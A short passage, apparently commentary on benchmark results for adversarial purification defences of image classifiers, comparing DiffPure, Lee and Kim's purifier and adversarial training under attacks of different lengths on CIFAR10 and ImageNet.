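Lee and Kim's purifier cleans each image eight times, lightly at first and more heavily at the end. It leads adversarial training by 3.0 points in these results, although the paper's text gives 3.9. DiffPure no longer has its original lead, but it still scores higher on ordinary images.

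The attack ran for only 20 steps on ImageNet, compared with 200 on CIFAR10. Under the longer attack on CIFAR10, DiffPure scored 46.8%, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size scored 66.0%. The rough tie on ImageNet may therefore be due to the weaker attack. The adversarially trained ImageNet network is also several years old, so its 38% or 39% is a baseline for judging DiffPure's 2022 claim but doesn't show what adversarial training can do in 2026.

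None of these tests with a small pixel bound reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 0% on either set of images, whereas pixel deflection, HGD and the transformations of Guo and colleagues all fell to 0% on ImageNet under small pixel changes. But DiffPure's 38.7% is only the accuracy that remained after a 20-step attack, and a longer attack with exact gradients could lower it.
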